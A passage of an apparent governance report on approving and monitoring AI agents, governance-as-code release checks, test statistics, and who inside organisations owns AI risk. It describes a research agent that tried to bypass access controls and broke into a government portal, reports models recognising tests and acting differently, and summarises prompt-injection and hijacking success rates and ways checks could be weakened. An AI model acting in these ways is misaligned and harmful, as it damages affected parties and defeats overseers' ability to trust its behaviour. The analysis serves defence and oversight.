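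For monitoring, the approval should specify which events raise an alarm and how soon someone must respond. In June, an obvious trigger would have been the agent's attempt to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, which came before it entered the Medicare portal. A rule that ended any run after one attempt to bypass an access control might have prevented the breach. Such a rule would sometimes misfire. If it did so once in a million runs, a billion runs would produce 1,000 false alarms. But each automatic stop would lose only one training exercise, and staff could focus on the cases in which an agent had got in.

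Somebody also needs the authority to stop more than one run. If an agent has broken into a government server, it may be sensible to disconnect every copy of the model until engineers understand why, but a junior engineer will hesitate to halt an expensive training programme. The approval should name the person on duty who may do this without asking permission. The June breach took place late on a Thursday morning, San Francisco time, so the hour would not have been an obstacle.

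The hardest condition to write is the one on contacting affected parties. An agent with access to the whole internet could break into almost anything, so OpenAI could not have kept a phone number for every possible victim. It could have kept a list of national cyber security centres, which can usually reach the right people in their own countries, and authorised a named employee to send a first notice within 24 hours. Engineers could also have labelled the agent's web traffic with OpenAI's name and an emergency address, so that staff at Services Australia would have known whom to contact if they had noticed strange requests that morning.

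Before the first run, someone would have to check that the alarms and the stop button work. An outside evaluator with access to the company could do that. The home insurer would need much the same conditions if it let its claims assistant look up repair prices online, although its list of permitted websites could be far shorter.

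## Deployment checks written as code

The approval of OpenAI's research agent needed conditions, and someone to check them before the first run. Supporters of "governance as code" want software to check such conditions. Engineers rewrite approval rules as tests that run before each release and during use, and the software blocks any version that fails. Governance and security staff would then work from the same tests and results.

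Checks written as code are meant to address a weakness of paperwork, which can go out of date while a model is in use. A model card might report a hallucination rate of 3%, meaning the model makes something up in 3% of its answers. If the live rate climbs to 9%, the card will still give 3% until somebody rewrites it. Paul and Nandy (2026) give this example in *Governance-as-Code* and add that model cards exist to inform readers, not to stop releases. In *AI Governance Is Not Policy. It Is Infrastructure*, Mushahwar and Wagner (2026) argue from a lawyer's perspective for automated evidence. At a legal technology fair, one of them asked a seller of "Responsible AI" software how it enforced its data policies. The representative showed a read-only PDF of an ethics charter and a list of user logins.

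### From a legal requirement to a blocked release

Paul and Nandy wrote 43 yes-or-no criteria, nearly all based on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Open Policy Agent, a free program, checks 15 criteria on data and risk management before deployment, 14 on robustness and bias at release, and 14 on human oversight and logging while the system is in use.

One of their two test cases is a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field and counts as high-risk because it bears on creditworthiness. The legal requirement in this example is that the chatbot be robust to an "appropriate" level. Engineers first turn that into something measurable, such as the share of attacks that the chatbot resists. For the test, they send it a set of hostile prompts, including hidden instructions and known jailbreaks. They then need a threshold, which Paul and Nandy calculate as follows:

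threshold = the higher of (floor) and (claimed level − tolerance)

The claimed level is the robustness the company reported in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop it has declared acceptable, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Suppose the company claimed 95%, tolerates a drop of three points and uses a floor of 90%. The threshold is then 92%, so the software blocks the release of a chatbot that resists fewer than 184 of 200 attacks.

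The last step is to store a record, indexed by article of the AI Act. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which describes a similar design without test results, lists what such a record could contain: the measurement, its value, the threshold, the decision, the time, the signer's key and a digital fingerprint of each supporting file. An auditor could use the record to work out why a version went live.

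The formula's weakness is that a company that claims less in its documentation gets an easier test, and only the floor limits how easy. Since the EU's cybersecurity standard for AI is still a draft, the company also picks the benchmark that supplies the floor. The software checks that the threshold is no lower than the floor, but the formula never produces a lower one, so the check can catch only a threshold that someone typed in by hand.

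Paul and Nandy reply that the law sets no numerical threshold, so every assessor has to invent one. Their pipeline stores each threshold with its source, so an outsider can dispute it, whereas a human auditor may never write theirs down. That is a good argument for recording thresholds, though a recorded threshold can still be too lenient.

Other criteria detect changes instead of measuring quality. The chatbot answers questions from a library of 84,000 documents. One rule compares the library's digital fingerprint with the one from the last assessment, and any difference triggers a new assessment, even if the model hasn't changed. A changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the answers got worse, only that the team should check them.

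### Results from two systems

Paul and Nandy compared their pipeline with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The pipeline found all eight problems that the audit had confirmed in the chatbot and all four in the other system, which writes marketing copy. The chatbot audit took 72 hours by hand and 18 with the pipeline. The pipeline saved time by collecting evidence faster. Most of the remaining work was judgement, with people spending 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures that the software had flagged.

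Some of the problems were serious. The chatbot's team had rebuilt its document library three times in six weeks, and the hallucination rate on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. Nobody had updated the chatbot's fact sheet. Of 200 attacks, 23% got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and 8% got it to give prohibited advice. Running all the checks before release added about 45 minutes, of which the robustness tests took 32.

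Paul and Nandy acknowledge that two systems are a small sample. Agreement with the manual audit can't reveal problems that both methods missed, and the reported coverage of 43 out of 43 includes only criteria they wrote themselves. They don't report a false-alarm rate or how much labour it took to write the rules. The 75% saving is therefore a fair estimate for repeating an audit on a system that already has the pipeline, but it is probably too high for a first audit.

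Most such proposals receive even less evaluation. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of this kind and found many prototypes but few long-term trials in real use. One of those studies looked at 85 open-source projects that use libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers routinely logged training scores and system performance but rarely logged fairness measures or privacy settings, so an automated check would often have had no data to work with.

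### Enforcing policy in real time

A check before release can't stop an approved agent from doing something harmful later. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes a system, AGIL, that would examine every interaction between an organisation's AI systems and its data or tools. AGIL would intercept each request, score its risk, and then permit, modify or deny the request, or pass it to a person. For instance, it might remove a customer's medical details from a prompt before the prompt reached an outside model. It would record each decision in a log that exposes later tampering. The whole process should take less than a tenth of a second.

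They argue that speed is necessary because people are too slow. They cite a security company's report of an intruder who moved from one computer to another in 27 seconds, less time than most people need to read an alert. But AGIL would still refer ambiguous cases to a person, so somebody has to decide in advance whether the agent waits for that person's decision, as it should for a payment.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi have described AGIL but not built it, as they acknowledge. For what they call validation, they considered in theory whether the design could have caught three past incidents. They estimate that it would have detected the March attack on LiteLLM in under five minutes, because the malware contacted unfamiliar addresses. This estimate assumes that AGIL would have been monitoring every computer that installed the package, including engineers' laptops and build servers.

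Parts of the idea have been measured. Nirujan and colleagues describe a monitored security system that detected a shift in its incoming data within 18 seconds while answering each request in about 50 milliseconds. The system ran the slow statistical calculations separately, so they didn't delay its answers. However, a monitor that runs this way can't block the first bad action.

False alarms are the obvious objection to real-time enforcement. Nirujan and colleagues report that teams that receive many alerts with little guidance sometimes ignore the monitoring or switch it off. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose introducing AGIL in stages over a year. It would first only observe, then log the decisions it would have made, and finally block actions by high-risk systems. This is sensible because the logged decisions could be used to measure the false-alarm rate, which their proposal does not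 give.

### How many tests a limit needs

Each of these checks measures only a sample of a system's behaviour, so luck affects the result. Suppose the chatbot's owner sets a limit of 5% on hallucinated answers, and a new version has a true rate of 9%. If the test has 50 independent questions, the version passes with two errors or fewer, which happens about 16% of the time. With 200 questions, it passes with ten errors or fewer, which happens about 3% of the time. With 500 questions, as in the chatbot case, it would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

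Small tests also block good versions. A version with a true error rate of 3% would fail the 50-question test about 19% of the time and the 200-question test about 4% of the time. Engineers who know this will be tempted to rerun a failed test. If the pipeline allows three attempts in total, each with 50 new questions, the version with the 9% error rate will pass about 41% of the time. The rule therefore has to limit reruns as well as errors.

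A stricter owner might want good evidence that the true error rate is below 5%, not just a sample below 5%. At the usual 95% confidence, even a perfect score on 50 questions is not enough, because a system with a true rate of exactly 5% would get one about 8% of the time. With 200 questions, the owner could allow only four errors, and the good version with the 3% rate would fail about 72% of the time. The owner would need more questions to avoid rejecting good software most of the time.

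*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a method for testing AI agents, deals with this by adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that could be luck. An inconclusive result could go to a person or lead to more tests. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and complex runs at $5 to $15 each, one check would cost between $25,000 and $75,000. Proponents can answer that most checks will cost far less. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, and stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%.

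Some rules are even easier to pass with a small sample. To test for bias, Paul and Nandy send the chatbot the same request with different personal details and measure eight features of the replies, such as how strongly it recommends something. The system passes if none of the eight differs significantly between groups. With 500 queries, they found differences in three of the features. A company that sent only 50 might have found none and passed, because a small sample often misses a real difference. The rule should therefore set a minimum number of queries.

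Declared numbers can be ambiguous too. The chatbot's team reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4%, and the pipeline flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. But precision depends much more on the number of answers reviewed than on their share of the total. The rule could mean that the sample must include at least one bad answer 95% of the time when 5% of all answers are bad. The team nearly met that standard, since a sample of 50 would do so about 92% of the time and a sample of 59 would reach 95%. The rule could also mean estimating the share of bad answers to within five points, which would take a sample of about 370.

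All these calculations assume that the questions are independent and represent real use. Two hundred rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten tests than to 200. In a report on statistical methods, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy in general, and warns that evaluators may not make clear which one they are estimating.

### Why averages fail against an attacker

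An attacker chooses the inputs and can try again after a failure. If a hidden instruction fools the home insurer's claims assistant once in 100 independent tries on average, the assistant would still pass a 5% limit, and a test with 50 tries would miss the weakness about 61% of the time. But an attacker who tries 200 times will succeed at least once about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Each failed try takes the attacker a few minutes, and if the assistant can pay claims on its own, a single success results in a fraudulent payment.

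Real attempts are not fully independent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude. Staff tried to hijack the agent into doing five tasks its user had not requested. Their average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some attacks must have kept failing when repeated.

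Inventing new attacks made a bigger difference. In one simulated workplace, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then designed attacks specifically for the model being tested, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time. A pipeline that reused only the old attacks would have kept reporting 11%.

Newer models resist attacks much better. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a separate test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. However, withstanding every attack in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. Determined people also find more successful attacks than test suites do. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest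 in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on each.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until someone does, a good test result before release is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in the months after it.

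### Thresholds, new attacks and limits on access

A security threshold should apply to an attacker's whole campaign, not to a single try. Suppose the insurer would accept a 1% chance that somebody succeeds within 200 independent tries. The attack would then have to work less than once in about 20,000 tries, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 test attacks without a success. Few companies will run that many before each release. Limiting the attacker's tries is easier. If the insurer suspends an account after five suspicious documents, an attack that works once in 100 tries has about a 5% chance of succeeding instead of 87%, provided that the attacker can't simply open more accounts.

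Thresholds should also differ by the harm an attack could do. The 57% average in the CAISI experiment combines five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting someone's files and demanding a ransom. The insurer might tolerate some attacks that spoil a draft letter, but block the release after even one that exports customer records.

The set of attacks needs regular additions from the company's own incidents and from people paid to invent new ones. Reusing attacks that beat the more robust models can save work, because in the contest these often worked against weaker models too. Engineers should also keep old attacks, in case an update brings back a weakness they had fixed. Hiding some attacks from the developers helps too, because they might otherwise tune the system to pass. Paul and Nandy concede that their robustness check is only as good as its attacks.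 But once a new attack is added, the pipeline automatically tests every later release against it, whereas a yearly audit might not use it for months.

Testing against a well-maintained set of attacks still leaves some risk, so the checks need to be combined with limits on what the system can reach. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, which show that the risk from prompt injection depended on where the model worked. In a constrained coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Added safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%.

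If the insurer's claims assistant has no credentials for the payment system, a successful injection can produce a bad draft but not a payment, however many times the attacker tries. Software can test this limit with far more certainty than it can test the model's judgement, by attempting a payment from the assistant's account and confirming that the payment system refuses it. A pipeline should probably give more weight to a few checks like this than to a more precise measurement of the attack success rate.

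### What the rules leave to people

No test can establish whether a use of AI is justified. Paul and Nandy's pipeline starts after someone has decided to use a chatbot to advise people and lawyers have classified the system. It also leaves out the company's quality management. Paul and Nandy treat these as legal or organisational judgements, which seems right. Even if the insurer knew its assistant's error rate to a tenth of a percent, it would still have to decide whether software should read customers' medical reports.

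A check can also confirm that something exists without confirming that it is any good. The pipeline verifies that the supplier of the chatbot's underlying model has published a machine-readable summary of the model's training data. The system passed because the supplier had published one, but a vague or misleading summary would also have passed. The bias test has a similar gap, because its eight measures might not change if the chatbot steered one group towards worse loans while using the same tone and confidence as it did with others. Paul and Nandy call the measures "a floor on checkability, not a ceiling", and even a rough measure of bias is an improvement, since the chatbot previously had none.

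Software can help with risk acceptance but can't do it. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) describes a design in which a system moves from a trial to controlled production only when a review board has the trial results, complete audit records and a recorded acceptance of the remaining risk. The process stops if logs are missing or a release can't be undone. A pipeline could enforce all these rules and withdraw permission when the acceptance expires, but it couldn't check whether the executive who signed had understood the risk or had only seen that all the other checks had passed.

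Paul and Nandy name misplaced confidence as the main danger of their approach. They answer that publishing every assumption invites people to challenge it. That works only if someone has the time and standing to do so. A company that saves 54 hours on an audit by using the pipeline could use a few of them to have an independent person question the thresholds.

Rules also go out of date. The pipeline was written for a start date of 2 August 2026, which the EU has since moved to December 2027 for this type of system. More often, a company will change what a system does without rewriting the rules. Nirujan and colleagues add that staff can interpret the same principle differently, so two teams may code "fairness" in incompatible ways. Proponents reply that a rule written as code at least shows exactly which interpretation each team chose.

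### Protecting the checks themselves

An attacker who controls the checks could get a failing system approved by lowering a threshold, deleting the difficult tests or submitting false measurements. In the design from *Building the ethical AI framework of the future*, other software sends measurements to the checking program, which returns a signed decision. The signature can show whose key approved which numbers, but not whether the numbers were true. Paul and Nandy present being able to change a threshold in the settings, without rewriting code, as an advantage. It would also make it easier for an intruder, or a manager facing a launch deadline, to weaken a check.

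Real-time enforcement would be an even more attractive target, because AGIL would read prompts, hold records of every decision and be able to block any AI system in the organisation. LiteLLM was in a similar position between applications and models, and criminals compromised it twice in a year, the second time using stolen identities to satisfy a release rule. An attacker inside AGIL could read confidential prompts, approve harmful actions or stop the organisation's AI systems.

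Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi accept that attackers may target AGIL and that it needs its own threat model. To keep the AI from governing itself, they propose that authorised people set the policies, thresholds and exceptions. They also propose a tamper-evident log, as do Paul and Nandy. These measures are useful, but the log reveals tampering only afterwards, and rules set by people offer little protection if an attacker can log in as one of those people. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* adds that AI coding agents may propose changes but may not merge them, deploy them or access secrets.

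The insurer could also run the checks under an account that its developers can't alter, and have the checking program take its own measurements. A governance officer would approve any lower threshold and a security engineer would approve any change to the tests, each using a physical key. Once a month, somebody could submit a deliberately faulty version of the assistant and confirm that the pipeline blocks it.

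## Who is accountable inside organisations

If a governance officer must approve any weaker test, a company needs such an officer and someone senior enough to settle disagreements between that officer and the security team. Companies have filled these posts in very different ways, and some have not filled them.

### What security chiefs report

In a 2026 survey, the security research and advisory firm IANS and the executive recruiter Artico Search asked chief information security officers (CISOs) which executive at their company is primarily accountable for AI governance. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 514 CISOs answered the questions on AI.

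| Company's annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO is accountable | Chief information officer (CIO) is accountable | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | CISO |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | CIO |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) |

Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs in each group said no single executive is accountable. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) gives the range as 14% to 19%. At the largest companies, the three posts in the table account for only 47% of answers, so more than a third must have some other arrangement, perhaps with a head of risk, legal affairs or data in charge.

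Many large companies now have a head of AI security. Among those with revenue of $10 billion or more, 18% have a dedicated post and another 47% combine the job with another leadership role. Coker compares this total of 65% with 9% of medium-sized companies and 6% of small ones, but the 6% appears to count only dedicated posts. Hinton reports that a further 38% of small companies combine the job with another role, bringing their total to 44%.

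Boards are further behind. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others have a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, and between 43% and 48% have no plans for one. Some of those boards may discuss AI in their audit or risk committees instead.

Some of these comparisons are unreliable because there are few large companies in the sample. Among 73 CISOs, the 22% for chief AI officers is 16 people and the 18% for CIOs is 13. Even if the 73 were a random sample, that four-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is too wide to conclude that large companies prefer a chief AI officer. The CISO's fall from 26% at the smallest companies to 7% at the largest is very probably real, since its margin of error is about eight points.

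Only CISOs answered these questions. A CISO may consider the CIO accountable while the CIO considers the CISO accountable, and the survey would record only the CISO's view. The sponsors also have an interest in the subject, since IANS advises security leaders and Artico earns fees when companies recruit them.

The answer depends on how the question is worded. Splunk, which sells security software, surveyed 650 CISOs for *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era* and reports that 96% are responsible for AI governance and risk management. The two surveys can both be right, because a CISO may be responsible for vetting models while the CIO is accountable for the whole programme. Neither figure shows whether the CISO can refuse a release.

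### Blame without authority

Many CISOs complain that they get the blame for AI risks they have no power to stop. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), which draws on a separate survey of 113 CISOs, describes security teams as "responsible for decisions they didn't make". TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports the same warning from experts, who say a CISO's authority must match their accountability.

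Marshall Erwin, chief information security officer (CISO) of the internet services company Fastly, cites a Fastly survey in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (2026). In the survey, 73% of organisations said the CISO is ultimately accountable for a breach. Yet IT operations staff help to manage incidents at 69% of organisations and cybersecurity teams at 64%, and the engineers who stop a particular attack may belong to neither group. When Fastly asked whether ownership was clear, 43% said yes and 43% said no.

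Erwin also reports that 94% of organisations have changed their policies on CISO liability. Some involved the board more or defined the CISO's role better, while others concentrated on legal protection. Erwin accepts that CISOs need legal support but points out that it doesn't get systems patched. After an incident, a board should ask whether the CISO had the means to deal with the risk, and who accepted the risk if the company delayed the repair.

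Fastly reports that half of the organisations it calls "AI-first" lack clear accountability, compared with 23% of the others. Among AI-first organisations, 44% say attackers directly exploited AI in their latest incident, compared with 6% of the others. These figures don't show that unclear accountability caused the incidents, because an organisation that runs more AI also has more of it to attack.

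CISOs' complaint that they are blamed for decisions they lack the authority to stop is mostly fair, though they have an obvious interest in making it. Suppose a home insurer's CISO warns that the AI claims assistant shouldn't pay claims without a handler, but the claims director, who controls the budget, launches it anyway. If a fraudster then exploits the assistant, the claims director should answer for the launch. The CISO should answer for whether the warning was clear and whether security staff monitored the system as agreed, and couldn't use a lack of authority as an excuse for never giving the warning. Without a signed risk acceptance, the board would have to rely on the two executives' memories of what was said.

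### Three ways to assign the two jobs

One option is to make the CISO accountable for both governance and security. Mike Gentile, chief executive of CISOSHARE, argues for this in *AI at the Crossroads*, writing that "security must lead, or organizations will stumble into risks they cannot contain". Security leaders suit the role because they combine technical depth, experience of managing risk and a view across departments, according to IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026). Gentile's company sells security programmes and IANS's customers include CISOs, so neither source is neutral.

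Making the CISO accountable for both AI governance and AI security makes most sense at a small company. A CISO already keeps lists of software, questions suppliers and runs the response to incidents. One person can withdraw approval for an AI assistant and cut off its access on the same afternoon, without risking a failed handover.

A CISO in charge of both AI governance and security ends up reviewing the security team's own work. ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious* describes a company whose internal AI agent let thousands of employees retrieve financial models, strategic documents and internal messages that they were not meant to see. The security team had set the agent up wrongly, and no hacker was involved. Vintz, whose company sells security software, uses the case to argue for involving several departments. Somebody from outside the security team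 might have asked which documents the agent could read. Security staff also have no special training in spotting problems such as an AI system undervaluing older houses.

A separate AI governance office avoids that conflict. Its staff can examine fairness, legal duties and purpose full-time, and review the security team's AI tools as they would any other team's. In *Who Owns AI Risk*, the accounting and advisory firm Cherry Bekaert argues for a strong chief AI officer because directors want to know which AI systems the company runs, what the risks are and how much it spends, and may lose confidence if they need four executives to answer. The firm says a chief AI officer must be able to refuse a project even if that slows adoption.

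That power is hard to use if the same person must also spread AI through the organisation. In Ontario's government, for example, the Chief AI and Technology Officer leads the division that plans and carries out the province's AI strategy. An executive whose success depends on more people using AI has a reason to approve doubtful projects, and the security team may be the only one to object. The head of a governance office should therefore not have adoption targets.

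The third option is to give both jobs to a committee. AI projects raise questions of law, security, data and business need, and no single executive knows enough about all of them. Deloitte describes the CISO's future role as "enterprise risk orchestrator", working with others who set the company's risk limits and choose its technology. Erwin also favours shared responsibility and reports that 62% of organisations say it improves response times. CISOs have also shared the work across companies. *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026) reports that more than 30 of them met weekly and wrote a joint toolkit for governing AI agents.

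CPO Magazine's *AI Risk Has an Ownership Problem* makes the usual objection to shared ownership, that at many companies the owner of AI risk is "everyone, which means no one". Committees are especially weak once a system is running. In Ontario, a steering committee endorses AI projects and a council of IT leaders approves them, but auditors found that the responsible ministry had not decided who would track projects after endorsement or set deadlines for doing so.

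*The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the standards body BSI, reports that some firms have a chief AI officer, some have added AI to the CIO's duties, and others rely on governance councils or leave AI to individual business units. It concludes that a title such as chief AI officer matters less than whether the person or team has authority, resources and reach across departments. That seems right, but firms should still name someone. A small company can reasonably give both AI governance and technical AI security to its CISO and ask an outsider to review the security team's own AI. A company that can afford two teams should keep them separate and use a committee for advice, with one named person making each decision.

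### Shadow AI in public bodies

All three arrangements depend on knowing which AI systems the organisation has. Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use without their organisation's approval or knowledge. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, July 2026) describes it as the most widespread of ten causes of failure in government.

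The paper reviews literature from four academic databases, along with official advice and the texts of governance frameworks, to find recurring ways in which AI undermines the governance of security. Despite its title, it does not select and compare cases of failure. It includes a cause if it is specific to AI, relevant to public bodies and traceable to both documented evidence and a way the institution works.

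The study's ten causes fall into seven areas. One cause is "speed asymmetry", meaning that staff can adopt an AI tool in minutes while new rules take months or years. Another is a "governance vacuum", in which no department's mandate covers front-line staff's use of AI. Others are procurement rules that ignore AI, exposure to suppliers' breaches, understaffed security teams and too many alerts. The rest are shadow AI, citizens' data going to foreign platforms, AI decisions that nobody can explain, and staff who know too little about AI.

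Salahuddin and colleagues then rated how well five frameworks cover each cause. These were NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and AI Risk Management Framework, ISO's standards for managing security and for managing AI, and COBIT, a guide to governing IT. All five received "None" for shadow AI. The researchers found that none had controls for detecting unapproved AI tools, requirements for handling them or registers of approved uses.

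This rating looks too harsh on the study's own scale, where "Partial" means relevant general guidance that an organisation must adapt substantially. The controls in ISO/IEC 27001 include web filtering and data leak prevention, both of which a security team could use against an unapproved chatbot. The ratings are also the researchers' own judgement, and the paper contains mistakes. It credits NIST's AI framework with an "Explain function", though the framework has only the four functions that the paper itself lists. It also states that none of the five frameworks addresses the governance vacuum, but its table rates all five "Partial" on that point. A narrower, more defensible claim is that none of the five explains step by step how to find unapproved AI tools and what to do about them.

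The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives a better idea of whether missing controls are the real problem. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 of the 55,000 staff it covered visited about 400 AI websites on the government's network, and a Microsoft security tool rated 244 of those sites as unsafe or unsecured. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only approved chatbot website, accounted for about 6% of staff's use of such sites. Only 3% of staff had completed the optional training course on responsible use.

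The security tool recorded which sites staff visited and how much they uploaded, but not what they uploaded, so the auditors could show only that staff might be exposing personal data. The safety ratings also deserve some caution because Microsoft supplies both the approved chatbot and the tool that rated its competitors.

Ontario's government had a tool to detect shadow AI and could block websites. In February 2025, the ministry warned staff about one AI site that the Canadian federal government and British Columbia were already blocking, and in March it blocked the site. But it left many other unsafe sites open until after the audit, when it blocked the high-risk ones. A more detailed framework might have prompted it to act sooner, but the main failure was that nobody turned the tool's findings into a decision. This supports the study's claim about the governance vacuum more than its ratings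 of the frameworks.

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that 73 of the US Department of Agriculture's 82 operational AI uses had started without a security authorisation. Their owners had declared them in the department's AI inventory, so they were not shadow AI. But they were missing from the system where the department keeps its security authorisations, so a simple comparison of the two lists would have revealed the problem.

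The inspectors also couldn't confirm that the inventory was complete, because it relied on an annual request for staff to report their own AI uses. The department had appointed a chief AI officer on time but missed later deadlines for updating its policies and managing high-impact AI. It has agreed that the chief AI officer and the CISO will set up a process for reviewing systems that add AI, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

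Auditors in New South Wales found similar gaps. Gliddon (2026) reports in *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk* that agencies did not consistently register their AI uses. According to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, the agencies themselves named unauthorised generative AI tools as one of their difficulties.

### An unapproved assistant in the company's email

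Suppose the home insurer's five-person complaints team is weeks behind and finds a free AI assistant that drafts replies to email. Each member clicks "Allow" on a screen from the insurer's email provider. The provider then issues the assistant's maker a token, a digital key that lets the assistant read and send messages without the employee's password. If each mailbox holds 30,000 messages, the maker can reach 150,000, including customers' medical reports and bank details. An outsider could also email the team hidden instructions telling the assistant to forward some of these messages.

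The insurer's approval register has no entry for the assistant because nobody applied for approval. If the governance office asks for updates every September and the team connected the assistant in March, it will go unrecorded for at least six months. Even then, the team's manager may leave it out because they think of it as an email add-on.

A register of approved tools can also miss new uses of those tools. In June 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported that staff were using approved general-purpose chat tools for clinical work without the safeguards the department required for a specialised note-taking tool. The register should therefore list each tool's name, what it does and for whom.

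Security staff can see more in the email provider's records, which list the outside applications with access to a mailbox, who allowed it, when, and with what permissions. These records may also show which messages the assistant opened, but not what its maker did with them. A web monitor like Ontario's would be less useful. It would record the team's visits to the maker's site when they signed up, but no uploads after that, because the assistant reads the mail from its maker's servers and nothing passes through the insurer's network.

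Once an analyst finds the connection, the security team should revoke the token immediately and save the logs. It doesn't need the committee's permission, because the committee never approved the assistant and so has no approval to withdraw. The analyst should also check whether the assistant sent or forwarded anything, and ask its maker to delete the messages. The privacy officer then decides whether the insurer must tell customers or a regulator. That decision can't wait for the next committee meeting. EU data protection law, for example, allows 72 hours to notify the regulator of many breaches.

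The head of AI governance decides what the complaints team may use instead. Refusing outright will probably fail, because the team is still weeks behind. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises Amazon Web Services' interviews with 154 executives. Some of their organisations use approval processes built for six-month IT projects. If a two-week experiment must wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and the policy ends up "pushing it underground". Amazon sells AI services and benefits from quick approvals, but the complaints team's behaviour fits this description.

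An approved tool may work better than the shadow AI tool. iTnews' *NSW Housing Development Authority largely cleared on shadow AI use* reports that staff at a New South Wales housing authority used a shadow AI tool for administrative work, and that an independent review judged the existing approved tools more effective at the same tasks. If the insurer has no suitable tool, the head of AI governance could grant a 30-day exception for one mailbox without medical files. Senior staff should follow the same procedure. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026) reports that the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA used ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the agency's block.

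To prevent a repeat, the insurer can set its email system so that only an administrator can connect a new application. Each request would then reach the governance office before any data leaves. But if the office takes a month to reply, employees may copy emails into a chatbot on their own phones, where the security team can't see it happening.

### Who should do what

The table shows a suggested division of duties for a company that has both a CISO and a separate head of AI governance. The executive whose department uses the system is accountable for its release, because that person benefits from it and usually controls the budget for fixing it. That executive also has a reason to overlook weaknesses, so the CISO and the head of AI governance can each object in writing. If either does, the chief executive must decide whether to release the system and sign the decision. The CISO shares the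 blame for a launch unless they objected to it.

At a smaller company, the CISO can take on the duties of the head of AI governance, except for AI that the security team buys or builds.

| Activity | Accountable person | Who does the work | What passes between the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Head of AI governance | Departments declare their AI uses; security staff search web, email and purchasing records for others | Security reports new finds weekly, and governance names an owner for each |
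| Threat modelling | CISO | Security engineers and the department that will use the system | Governance adds possible harm to customers, and the finished model goes to whoever decides on release |
| Release | Executive of the department that will use the system | Validators check its results, and testers attack it | The CISO and the head of AI governance agree or object in writing; engineers receive the signed limits |
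| Exceptions | Head of AI governance, or the chief executive if that person is asking | Security engineers restrict the data and permissions | Engineers receive an end date and remove access on that day |
| Changes | Executive who signed the release | Engineers compare each change with a written list of triggers, such as a new model or permission | Both teams review any change on the list; for urgent fixes, they review afterwards where the law allows |
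| Incidents | CISO | Analysts contain the system and save the evidence | Governance receives the incident record the same day, and a suspended system needs a new release decision |
| Retirement | Executive who signed the release | Engineers revoke credentials and delete data | Governance closes the inventory entry after seeing proof that the old credentials no longer work |
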